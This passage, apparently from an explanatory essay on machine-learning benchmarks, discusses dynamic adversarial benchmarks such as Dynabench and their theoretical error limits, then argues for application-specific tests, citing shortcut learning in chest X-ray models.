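Another idea is to keep making the benchmark harder. *Dynabench* (2021) introduced a platform for doing this with language models. People look for examples that fool the current model, researchers add these to the data and train a new model, and the process repeats.

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses how much models can improve when each round of a benchmark adds examples that earlier models got wrong. Suppose researchers can always train a model whose error on the current data is at most $\varepsilon$. After three rounds, a majority vote of the three models has an error on the order of $\varepsilon^2$, provided the starting data are similar enough to the target data. If $\varepsilon$ is 10%, that is about 1%, up to a constant factor. The vote does better than a single model because later models also train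 on earlier models' mistakes, and the vote is wrong on an example only if at least two of the models are wrong.

After that, progress can stall. A later model may forget examples that earlier ones got right, and in some cases more rounds never reduce the error below the order of $\varepsilon^2$. Wrong labels make the problem worse, because a correct answer to a mislabelled example looks like a mistake, and the benchmark gradually fills up with such examples. Shirali and colleagues found that a layered design, which runs several of these processes and combines their results, can reduce the error to the order of $\varepsilon^3$ but is much more complicated to organise.

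The theorem shows only that progress can stall after three rounds. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes a language experiment that ran for 20 rounds and stopped because the model's performance was beginning to level off. People also found it harder to fool the model as it improved.

A changing benchmark is better for finding weaknesses in image classifiers than for ranking methods, because scores from different rounds aren't comparable unless someone retests the older models. Images chosen to fool one model can also be unfair to similar ones, as happened with ImageNet-A, whose images were chosen to fool ResNet-50.

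### Tests drawn from applications

Raji and colleagues prefer benchmarks for concrete tasks with a clear purpose. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that 80% accuracy might be good enough for sorting irises, but someone planning to eat a wild mushroom would want at least 99%. The practical value of a 0.3-point gain depends on the task, and an average over many datasets hides this. For broader questions about a model, Raji and colleagues recommend other methods, such as analysing its errors, scoring it separately on different groups of people, and measuring its energy use.

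ImageNet accuracy was a poor way to choose among strong networks for images of eye disease or cassava leaves, which supports testing networks on the kind of data they are intended for. But a dataset from the intended application can mislead too. Liao and colleagues describe models that seemed good at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition, and the models had learned to detect the drain. Performance fell by more than 20% on the most important cases, patients who had not yet been treated.

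Methods also become harder to compare if every research group picks its own application tests, as with the 401 benchmarks for satellite images. Agreeing on a few datasets for each application would keep most of the advantages of shared benchmarks. The inventor of the method with the 0.3-point gain could then report results on CIFAR-10 to compare it with earlier work, and on a shared set of X-rays or satellite images as evidence that it is useful there.
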